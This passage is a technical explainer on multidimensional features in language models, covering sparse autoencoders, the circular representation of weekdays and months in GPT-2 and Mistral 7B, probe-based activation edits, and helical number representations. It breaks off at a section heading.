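# Methods for Finding and Changing Multidimensional Features in Neural Networks

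## Features, directions and subspaces in a neural network

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of it assumes that each concept has its own direction, and that the further the list of numbers extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This assumption doesn't fit some concepts well, such as days of the week, months, hues and positions in a line of text. Each of these has many values in a fixed order, which for some is a cycle, and researchers have found the values arranged along circles and curves that span two or more directions. Such concepts are called multidimensional features. Tools built for single directions can miss these features or split them into pieces, and changing the numbers along one direction may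 not change the feature as intended.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token position. This vector is called the activation, and d is usually in the thousands. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each activation is a point in d-dimensional space, so we can study which inputs produce points that are close together and which lines or surfaces the points lie along.

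A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the form this takes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two parts: every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and the activation is a sparse sum of such features. In symbols,

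x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ,

where x is the activation, vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is a number for how strongly the input has that feature. "Sparse" means that nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any one input. A sentence about tennis involves very few of the things a model can represent.

The number of features n may exceed the number of dimensions d, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the interference that results. At most d directions can all be at right angles to one another in a d-dimensional space, so when there are more features than dimensions, some directions overlap, and a reading along one also picks up a little of the others. Sparsity keeps this interference tolerable, because overlapping features seldom occur together and a nonlinear decoder can discard small stray signals. In the extreme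 case, two features share a single dimension, for example one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. As both become rarer, a decoder that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers each of them almost perfectly, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

If the hypothesis holds, reading a feature and changing it are both simple. A linear probe reads the feature by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights fitted so that the sum predicts the property. Linear steering changes the feature by replacing the activation x with x + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α is the size of the push, and then running the rest of the network as usual. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one axis to the activations is enough to change the language of a model's output,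 but removing the same axis does not fully suppress that language, which suggests that several subspaces carry it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost at right angles, unless both vectors have lengths close to one, so a probe that predicts well may not provide a good direction for steering.

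The language axis came from principal component analysis (PCA), which nearly all work on multidimensional features uses somewhere. PCA takes a cloud of points and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variance, and so on. If the first k directions hold nearly all the variance, the cloud lies close to a flat subspace of k dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the activations of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku separately for each character position in a line, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six components held 95% of their variance. A linear probe also predicted the position with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.985, but this shows only that some projection of the activations rises with the count, not that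 the model keeps its count along a single line.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA returns at most d directions, all at right angles, so it cannot list features in superposition. The usual tool for that is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E and applies ReLU, which gives m numbers, with m normally much larger than d. Its decoder multiplies these by a matrix D to rebuild the activation. Training looks for the E and D that minimise, summed over a large set of activations,

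‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀, with z = ReLU(Ex).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, counts the nonzero entries of z, and λ sets how much additional squared error is acceptable for one fewer nonzero entry. The count has no useful gradient for training, so researchers either replace it with a smoother penalty or keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Most versions also include bias terms.

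Each of the m units is called a latent. Latent i has an activation, the number zᵢ, and a decoder direction, the i-th column of D. The columns together form the dictionary. Because zᵢ is never negative, a latent's contribution always lies on a ray from the origin along its decoder direction. The design of an SAE therefore assumes that features are one-dimensional. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an SAE with low reconstruction error must still preserve any curves in the activations. However, it may spread one curve over many latents, none of which means much by itself.

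### Why the week needs a plane

If we number the days of the week from a = 0 for Monday to a = 6 for Sunday and place each at the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), they are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
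| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A single direction separates the seven days less well than the plane does. The first coordinate gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, and likewise Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The second gives all seven days different values, but Tuesday and Wednesday differ by only 0.19, and the days closest in value to Monday are Thursday and Friday. Along any direction in the plane, at least two days are within 0.2 of each other, whereas neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart. This is because any value that varies continuously around a circle must rise from its lowest point to its highest and then fall back through the same values.

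The days could instead be placed along a line, numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Each day then has a distinct value, but Sunday is six steps from Monday, while every other pair of neighbouring days is one step apart. On the circle in the plane, a rotation by 2π/7 moves any day forward by one, but on the line this requires adding 1 for Monday through Saturday and subtracting 6 for Sunday.

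The circle shows why we need to distinguish intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is one, since a single number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is two, since the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane. For some other curves the gap is wider. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, re-examined the circles of weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues had plotted in two dimensions for the open model Mistral 7B, and found that they also extend into a third dimension.

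Modell and colleagues suggest that a network uses more dimensions for a concept than the concept's topology requires because the extra bends make more functions of the concept available to linear operations, on which each layer depends heavily. A linear readout can recover position along a plain arc. If later layers also use the position's square, cube and other polynomials up to order p, a linear readout can recover them all from a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a compromise between using N separate dimensions for N counts, which would be wasteful, and using a single dimension, which would not be expressive enough.

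The number of dimensions a concept takes up varies between concepts and between models. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the row of a table needs one to four principal components, depending on the model, while the magnitude of a number needs four or five in all three models tested. These counts depend on how much variance one ignores. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns against treating the later components left out of a clean-looking projection as noise, because they may put the values at the right distances from one another.

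### Sums of subspaces and sums of manifolds

Engels and colleagues keep the idea that an activation is a sparse sum, and give each feature a subspace in place of a direction. Their multidimensional superposition hypothesis reads

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … ,

where fᵢ is now a short vector, for instance the two coordinates of a weekday, and Vᵢ is a matrix that places it in activation space. The subspaces of different features must be nearly orthogonal: the dot product of a unit vector from one with a unit vector from another never exceeds a small number δ. Each fᵢ must also be irreducible, which means roughly that it does not split into independent features or into features that never occur together. This condition carries much of the content. Without it, anyone could bundle a handful of unrelated one-dimensional features and call the bundle multidimensional.

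Points can be arranged in different ways within the same subspace. Modell and colleagues write each feature's contribution as a non-negative number, which measures how strongly the feature is present, times a unit vector in the feature's subspace. The unit vector can change with the input, and the ordinary linear hypothesis is the case in which it never does. If there is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between the concept's values and the unit vectors, topology constrains the layout, so a timeline must form a curve with two ends and a yearly cycle must form a closed loop.

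Bhalla and colleagues take the further step of making the curved set itself the unit. In their additive mixture of manifolds,

x = p₁ + p₂ + … ,

each pᵢ is a point on its own manifold, and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one activation. Manifold i has a small intrinsic dimension and sits in a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions; superposition arises when the kᵢ add up to more than d. If every manifold is a ray, the linear representation hypothesis comes back as a special case. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks obey this model. They use it as a setting in which they can prove things, and they describe the word "manifold" itself as partly convention and partly hope.

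*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tests the additive part directly on activations from time series that differ in mean and spread. The test starts from the centroid (average activation) for one combination of mean and spread, adds one displacement that depends only on the mean and another that depends only on the spread, and compares the sum with the centroid measured for the new mean and spread. The paper also mentions a competing picture, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which concepts are regions with flat sides and corners (polytopes) and an activation is a sum of points from several of them. Under this hypothesis, an activation can have more than one valid decomposition, so the search for a network's true list of features would be partly ill-posed.

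### Are such features linear, and are they many or one?

Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Engels and colleagues call the weekday circle linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Olah replies that Anthropic's earlier definition had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He reserves "linear" for the second, which comes to two requirements. Features combine by addition, and a feature grows stronger or weaker by scaling, so that each point of a manifold moves along its own ray and the whole manifold shrinks toward the origin as the feature fades. The weekday circle seems to behave this way. In GPT-2 the first principal component of the weekday latents tracks intensity, so Engels and colleagues describe the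 full shape as a cone. (Whoever counts intensity as a coordinate will give a circular feature an intrinsic dimension of two; the usual practice is to leave it out.)

Olah's usage of "linear" leaves little to dispute about the word, but others use it differently. According to the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, it has at least three distinct meanings in the literature. The distinction matters to Olah for practical reasons. If features have several dimensions but still add and scale, most existing interpretability methods need only small changes. If they do not add and scale, researchers must revisit basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

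Under the same definition, every ray of a multidimensional feature has a fixed meaning, so one can describe the feature as a continuous family of one-dimensional features. This raises the question of whether the manifold is more than a convenient summary of that family.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest current case for one-dimensional units. They assume a fixed set of "atomic" features and derive that larger SAEs should recover more of that set. In two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, about 70% of the decoder directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. They also fed one of the models the 366 strings that name a day of the year, kept only the activations of twelve month-related latents, and ran PCA on them. This recovered the manifold of dates.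 The same method recovered the manifold of 374 colours from eight colour latents. This procedure doesn't use the decoder directions, so each manifold's shape comes entirely from how the latents' activations vary together.

This shows, as Peng and colleagues claim, that curved structure is consistent with a list of one-dimensional features. It is weaker evidence that the list is the better description, because the same twelve activations would trace the same loop if the network held a loop and each latent covered part of it. Peng and colleagues also picked the latents by exploratory inspection, and they studied embedding models, which may differ from models that generate text. Gurnee and colleagues described the character count both ways and treat the two descriptions as views of one object. In their experience, the list of latents is the description one can find without knowing the variable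 in advance. But the list breaks the mechanism into many small parts, which they call a "complexity tax". Once someone has identified the curve, using it reduces this complexity.

Evidence could still favour a single continuous feature over separate features for each day, or the reverse. Olah suggests testing for continuity. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B and found that the representation of "very late" on a given day shifts toward the next day. This result is suggestive, but separate features for Monday and Tuesday, each half active, would also produce a point between the two days. On a seven-day circle, that point would be only about 10% closer to the centre than the arc is, which would be hard to see in a scatter plot.

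Olah also suggests asking whether the manifold has a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that parameterise it in a particularly natural way. Dictionaries trained separately should divide the curve at the same places if it has such a basis, and at different places if it doesn't. Bhalla and colleagues offer the lack of a privileged basis as one explanation of why SAEs trained on the same data disagree. The limited evidence is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues report that their character-count latents recur in dictionaries of different sizes, though some of them split. The 70% figure from Peng and colleagues covers latents of every kind, without separating out those that share a curve. Hue or character count would be a better test than months, which have names, so text about them is already divided into twelve.

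Researchers may learn more by changing activations than by observing them. Engels and colleagues concede that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical and involves no intervention. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B from one centroid to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. However, fading one feature out while fading another in might produce much the same result. A more informative experiment would test one rule across many values. If a network represents the week as a circle, a single rotation of the plane should move every day forward by the same amount, including days that were not used to fit the rotation. There would be no reason to expect this if the days were seven features with unrelated directions.

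## Finding and editing the circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by sorting the latents of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then edited the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models completed sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", and measured how much the answers changed to match the edit.

### Grouping latents by direction

The dictionary of an SAE is a list in no particular order. If ten latents together cover one circle, they may sit anywhere among tens of thousands of others. Engels and colleagues look for such groups by comparing decoder directions. Their measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The procedure has four steps:

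1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions, and divide the latents into clusters with similar directions.
2. Take one cluster, run the SAE on a large set of activations, and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. Drop the activations on which no latent in the cluster is active.
3. Rebuild each remaining activation from the cluster's latents alone.
4. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations, and look for a shape that does not break up into simpler features, either by eye or with a statistical test.

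Setting the other latents to zero matters because the activation at the word "Monday" also depends on the sentence around it, and PCA on the raw activations would mix the effects of that context with the differences between days.

The method works only if the latents that cover a circle have similar directions, and the sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect this. Take a circle of radius one, centred on the origin. Each latent can only contribute along its own ray, so the SAE reconstructs most points from the two latents on either side. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' activations. This sum averages 1.65 around the circle with three latents 120° apart and 1.03 with ten latents 36° apart, and it can never fall below 1. Penalising the number of active latents has a similar effect. If the SAE may use only one latent per point, the largest squared error is 0.75 with three latents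 and about 0.10 with ten. Under either penalty, an SAE with latents to spare does better by using more of them on the circle, which reduces the angle between neighbours.

Engels and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. An SAE with two latents, trained on points from a single circle, used both latents on every input and relied on its bias term to shift the circle. An SAE with ten latents spread them around the circle and used only a few at a time. Engels and colleagues then trained an SAE with 64 latents on points from two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. The latents that remained in use lay almost exactly in one plane or the other, and clustering them into two groups recovered both circles. This was an easy case, because the planes were at right angles, each point came from only one circle, and the researchers set the number of clusters to two.

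*Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models*, an explainer on this work, gives the same argument from sparsity but goes too far in describing all the directions in a cluster as similar to one another. On a ring of ten latents, opposite latents have a cosine of −1, and they end up in the same cluster only because a chain of close neighbours connects them.

An SAE might still represent a plane with two latents that are nearly always active together. Their directions need not be similar, but they would be active on mostly the same tokens. Engels and colleagues therefore also propose clustering by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. However, they used only the cosine similarity between directions to find the clusters they report in language models, and later work has found that clustering by cosine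 similarity misses many manifolds.

The clustering method differed between the two models. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues took about 25,000 latents from an existing SAE at layer 7 and divided them into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which splits a network of similarities into a preset number of groups. Their own SAEs for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents each, and they found spectral clustering hard to run on so many. Instead, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster.

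Two links per latent are enough to connect a ring. The cosine threshold of 0.5 is more restrictive, since neighbours in a flat, evenly spaced ring around the origin reach it only if the ring has at least six latents. Fewer are enough if all the latents also share a common component, as they would on a cone. In Mistral 7B, the number of links per latent had little effect on whether the weekday cluster appeared, but the threshold mattered. Nearly all latents merged into one cluster if it was too low, and each latent ended up in its own cluster if it was too high.

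### Separable features and mixtures

The last step of the procedure needs a precise test of whether a cluster's feature is irreducible. Engels and colleagues call a feature f reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts, Rf + c = (a, b), whose joint probability distribution p has at least one of these forms:

- separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
- mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

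In a separable feature, a and b are independent. Latitude and longitude are the usual example, because you can infer little about a place's longitude from its latitude. In a mixture, δ(b) means that b is exactly zero for a share w of the inputs. These inputs therefore lie in a lower-dimensional space, and the two parts of the distribution do not overlap. The simplest example is a one-hot code, in which each value has its own axis and only one axis is used at a time.

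Real activations are noisy and seldom fit either form exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the two yes-or-no conditions with measures of degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

and the minimum is over all rotations. I(a; b) is the mutual information of a and b, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If S is close to zero, some rotation makes the two parts nearly independent. The ε-mixture index is

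M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. In two dimensions, this is the largest share of points that fit into a thin strip around some straight line. The strip's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

Neither index is sufficient alone. Two independent coordinates spread evenly over a square have an S of zero, but no strip with ε = 0.1 holds more than about 11% of the points. In a one-hot code with two equally common values of varying strength, each coordinate is zero whenever the other is in use, so the two share one bit of information. The code therefore passes the separability test, but a strip along either axis holds at least half the points.

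Seven equally common weekdays, evenly spaced around a circle, have an S of 1.95 bits, which is far from separable. But a strip along the line through any two days contains 2/7 of the points (29%), however thin it is, so the seven points are a mixture under the strict definition. On a continuous circle, the share is about 22% for ε = 0.1 and shrinks towards zero as ε does. This is one reason it matters whether a network also uses the arcs between the days.

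The indices have no natural cut-off. Engels and colleagues describe one synthetic feature, with 17.8% of its points in the strip, as unlikely to be a mixture, and another, with 25.9%, as likely to be one. They acknowledge that the degree of reducibility may be subjective. They estimate both indices only in two dimensions. To estimate S, they try 1,000 rotation angles and count points in a 40 by 40 grid. To estimate M, they use gradient descent to search for the best strip.

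Engels and colleagues considered a second definition, based on interventions instead of statistics. A subspace represents a quantity if replacing the part of an activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from any other prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The representation is multidimensional if no smaller subspace can replace it. They did not adopt it as their main definition because it needs a particular set of prompts, and they wanted a method that could find features without knowing in advance what to look for.

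### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues plotted the first four principal components of about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters and inspected the plots by eye. Three clusters contained clear circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, all in order.

The order of the points is the most persuasive part of this result, because the clustering uses only decoder directions and has no information about the calendar. Seven points can be ordered around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one of these matches the week. Twelve months can be ordered in almost 20 million ways, so chance is not a plausible explanation for their order, even with 500 clusters to choose from.

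The two indices support the finding less strongly. Engels and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 clusters by multiplying S by 1 − M, with ε = 0.1. The weekday cluster came 9th, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th. They also ranked the clusters on each index separately and gave each cluster the better of its two ranks. The weekdays then came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. Many of the clusters that score as well as the circles have no obvious interpretation. The indices can help researchers decide which clusters to inspect first, but a high score does not show that a cluster represents a recognisable concept.

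The weekday feature is closer to a cone than a circle, with intensity along the cone's axis, so the first two principal components may not show the circle. In Mistral 7B, the circle lies in the plane of the cluster's second and third components, so a search restricted to the first two would find only a side view of the cone.

For Mistral 7B, the graph method produced about 2,700 clusters at layer 8, each with 2 to 1,000 latents. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them and found circles for days and months, but no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also included tokens for "weekend", which fell between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter", which fell between December and January. One would expect these placements if position on the circle represents time and not just the identity of a day or month.

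### Replacing the day

To find out whether a model uses the circle, Engels and colleagues gave it problems whose answers depend on the starting day or month. They used prompts like "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months give 144 month prompts. An answer counts as correct if the right day or month has the highest logit (the score a model gives each possible next token) among all the days or months.

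| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 cannot do the task even though it has the circles. A clean circle in a model's activations is therefore not evidence that the model can calculate with it.

The other two models made different kinds of errors. Mistral 7B got 18 weekday prompts wrong, and 13 of those answers were one day too early. It made no errors when the duration was one or two days, but got all seven prompts wrong when it was seven days. Of its 19 errors on months, 17 were one month too early. These near misses suggest that the model works with an ordered quantity, although a person who counts the starting day as day one would make the same mistake. Llama 3 8B answered "Tuesday" or "Thursday" in 18 of its 20 weekday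 errors, however far those days were from the correct one.

The edit applies to the activation at the token for the starting day, at one chosen layer. It begins by fitting a circular probe. Let xⱼ be this activation for prompt j, and let aⱼ be the day's number, again counted from 0 for Monday. PCA over all the prompts gives the top five components, which form the rows of a matrix W. The probe is a matrix P that turns these five numbers into two, chosen to minimise

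Σⱼ ‖P W xⱼ − circle(aⱼ)‖², with circle(a) = (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7).

For months, 12 replaces 7. Reducing the activation to five components before fitting the probe limits overfitting, because a probe on thousands of dimensions could fit 49 prompts perfectly whatever the activations contained.

To change the starting day to a′, the edit replaces the activation with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(a′) − P W x̄),

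where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point in the plane back into five components. If we apply the probe to x*, the result is exactly circle(a′). The formula printed in the paper subtracts x̄ itself from circle(a′). This cannot be right as written, because x̄ has thousands of entries and circle(a′) has two, so the version above passes x̄ through the probe first. The correction should make little numerical difference. The seven days are equally common in the prompts and their points on the circle average to zero, so P W x̄ is also close to zero if the probe fits well.

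The edit uses only the number of the new day, not an activation from a prompt that contains it. The formula omits the original xⱼ, so the edit discards everything else at that position, and every prompt with the same target day gets the same activation, whatever its duration. Engels and colleagues did this because the model may hold other copies of the starting day outside the plane, which could interfere with the edit. Later layers can still read the duration from its own token.

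A more conservative form of subspace patching would keep the rest of the activation:

x* = xⱼ + WᵀP⁺(circle(a′) − P W xⱼ).

If the edit works when the rest of the activation is averaged out, the plane contains enough information to set the starting day. If it also works when the rest stays in place, any copy of the day elsewhere in the activation is too weak to override the plane.

### What the edits changed

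At each layer, Engels and colleagues tried every other starting day or month on every prompt, for a total of 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. For each edit, they measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the correct answer for the new day or month. The more negative this difference, the further the edit moved the model toward the new answer.

Three other replacements served as comparisons for the circular edit. The first replaced the entire activation at that layer with the activation from a prompt containing the new day, which was treated as an upper bound on what an edit at that position can achieve. The second replaced only the top five components. The third replaced the activation with the average over all prompts, which removes the starting day without putting in a new one. In the early layers of both models, the circular edit had almost as much effect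 as replacing the entire activation, and usually more than replacing the five components. All the edits lost their effect after about layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

The two-dimensional circular edit probably worked better than the five-component edit, even though the plane lies inside the five-dimensional subspace, because it averaged out the dimensions that the five-component edit left unchanged. The plane is enough to set the day once the other dimensions are averaged out. But replacing the top five components worked less well than replacing the entire activation, so the model probably also represents the day outside those components. Under the intervention-based definition, which leaves the other dimensions unchanged, the plane would not qualify as a full representation of the day.

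Engels and colleagues then moved the activation to points the model would not normally produce. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they varied the radius from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the angle in 100 steps, and recorded the model's top answer at each point for durations of two to five days. The answers formed wedges around the centre. The top answer mostly stayed the same along a ray from the centre, but changed from one day to the next around the circle. Engels and colleagues conclude that the model represents the starting day by the angle. The wedges are hard to reconcile with the model representing the day by position along a single line, which would produce parallel stripes.

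However, wedges would also appear if the model had a separate readout for each day, pointing in seven directions within the plane, and its answer was the day with the largest readout. A more serious problem is that the probe has some freedom to create a circle where there isn't one. The seven average activations for the days differ in at most six dimensions, and the probe can use five. If the days were arranged at random within those six dimensions, a linear fit to five of them would still reproduce about five sixths of the variation in the target circle on average, regardless of the order of the days around it. An edit through such a probe would insert a blend of several days, with the target day as the largest part, and the answer might well change as intended. For months, the same calculation gives five elevenths, so a good fit is stronger evidence of a circle.

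None of the baselines fits the probe to the days in a scrambled order and compares the effects, which would be a useful control. Two other results make it unlikely that the arrangement is random. One is that the top two principal components alone show the days or months in a circle at many layers of both models, even though PCA uses no labels. The other comes from editing the circle that the SAE had already found.

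### Editing the plane found by the SAE

Engels and colleagues projected the activations from the weekday task onto the plane of the weekday cluster from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where they again formed a circle. The researchers then fitted a circular probe within this plane, repeated the edits, and compared the results with those from the probe fitted to the top five components.

This is a stricter test of the circle because a linear map from one plane to another can rotate, stretch, skew or reflect a set of points, but cannot otherwise change their order around the centre. If the days were not already in calendar order, no probe within the plane could put them in order. The plane also came from ordinary text rather than the task's prompts, although the researchers had chosen the cluster and its two components because they showed a circle.

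| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Logit difference, edit at layer 8 | Logit difference, edit at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Top five components of the task activations | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Plane of the SAE cluster | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The probe on five components did better than the SAE plane at the layer where it was fitted. Its logit difference of −2.58 means the model gave the new answer about 13 times the probability of the old one, as a geometric mean over the edits. For the SAE plane, the ratio was about 7.5. At layer 6, edits with the probe left the two answers about equally probable, while the ratio for the SAE plane rose to about 10.

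Neighbouring layers of a transformer usually have similar representations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A probe that fails two layers away has probably picked up directions that fit the prompts at layer 8 but are mostly unrelated to how the model generally represents the day. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may be finding features that are "more true", or at least more robust. The comparison supports this, but it covers only one model, one task and one SAE. Even so, the comparison is the best evidence in their work that the circle existed before anyone fitted a probe to it and that Mistral 7B uses it.

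### Points between the days

The edits place activations at the seven days or in a grid around them, and the SAE plots mostly show seven separate clumps. The evidence for points on the arcs between days comes from layer 30 of Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues found that "very late" on a given day shifted the activation towards the next day and "very early" shifted it towards the day before. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

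Points between the days would lower the feature's mixture index, but no edit shows that the model uses these positions. Layer 30 also comes long after the layers where the model copies the starting day to the last token in the arithmetic task, so the test does not show that the circle is continuous in the layers where the edits worked.

### How the model represents the answer

The edits change the starting day, which is one input to the sum. To study how the model produces the answer, Engels and colleagues also swapped the outputs of individual parts of the model between pairs of prompts. They found a rough sequence. MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately, first work on the tokens for the starting day and the duration. Attention heads, which move information between positions, then copy the results to the last token, where more MLPs produce the answer.

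PCA on the last token showed no circle for the answer, because the starting day and the duration account for too much of the variance. Engels and colleagues therefore developed explanation via regression, in which one fits the activations as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the input and examines the remainder. They first used a separate function for each starting day and each duration, which removes everything that depends on only one of the two. In the remainder at layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the top two components showed a clear circle, with the points ordered by the correct answer.

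The model has one circle for the input and another for the answer, but later evidence indicates that models do not compute calendar sums on the circle. Engels and colleagues suggested that the model might add by rotating, so that a duration of two days would turn the starting angle by two sevenths of a full circle, but they did not find a small set of neurons that does this. Small networks trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) do use trigonometric methods of this kind. Both models also failed at the same sums in plain notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so whatever method they use for the calendar is not a general one for modular addition. The edits are still valid evidence that the model reads the starting day from the plane, since they do not depend on how it does the addition.

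### Why so few circles

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral 7B and found five clear circles, all about the calendar. They say they do not know why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some clusters that scored well. Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, which their plots and tests would handle badly. The clustering may also be too weak to find these features, or there may not be many.

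A result in the paper's appendix gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously. It contains a proof that a network can fit a number of nearly orthogonal subspaces that grows exponentially with d, the size of the activation, so multidimensional features do not rule out superposition. But the exponent in this guarantee is proportional to d divided by the square of the subspaces' dimension, so going from one dimension to two divides it by four. If the guarantee is close to the true limit, training a network that needs room for many features should strongly favor giving each one as few dimensions as possible. However, the proven upper bound is far above the guarantee, so an extra dimension may reduce the number of features that fit by much less.

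The search was also small. It covered one layer of GPT-2 and mainly one layer of Mistral 7B, and no model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters. A person had to look at each plot, and a single plot for Mistral 7B could take up to 20 minutes to generate. Someone inspecting plots this way can easily recognise a circle with well-known labels, but would find it harder to recognise a four-dimensional curved surface for a concept without a name. The later finding that clustering by cosine similarity misses manifolds suggests that the method caused at least part of the shortage.

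## Number helices, and calendar sums done in base 10

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle without assuming a shape, and left open whether a model adds days by rotating along it. With numbers, researchers can guess the shape in advance, write it as a formula, fit it to the activations, and test whether the model still works when the fitted values replace the real ones. This approach has produced a detailed account of how language models add. Later work found that one of these models also uses ordinary addition for calendar questions, even though it represents the months on a circle.

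### Fitting a helix to numbers

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B compute sums a + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, respectively. Most of the analysis is on GPT-J, because its MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's.

In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, the first principal component rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, also shows strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 repeats with the last digit, and a wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. (The peak at 2 appears in a sequence of 360 numbers but not in one of 361, so this step is only a rough guide.) Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period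 of 100, partly because the number system is base 10. They model the activation for the number a as

h(a) = C B(a), with B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

B(a) is a list of 2k + 1 numbers, and the matrix C maps this list into activation space. With one period, the points form an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while it moves along an axis. With several periods, several circles share one axis, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 give nine functions, but one of them, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a.

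To fit C, they reduce the activations to 100 principal components, use linear regression to predict these components from B(a), and map the result back to the full activation space. The circular probe that Engels and colleagues used instead predicts a circle from the activations, so it can ignore anything in them that doesn't help. The helix has to reproduce the activations themselves, and is unlikely to do this well by chance. The token for a comes before b, so its activations don't depend on b and there are only 100 different ones to fit. If these were arranged at random, eight functions would account for only about 8% of their variance.

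### Replacing a number with its fit

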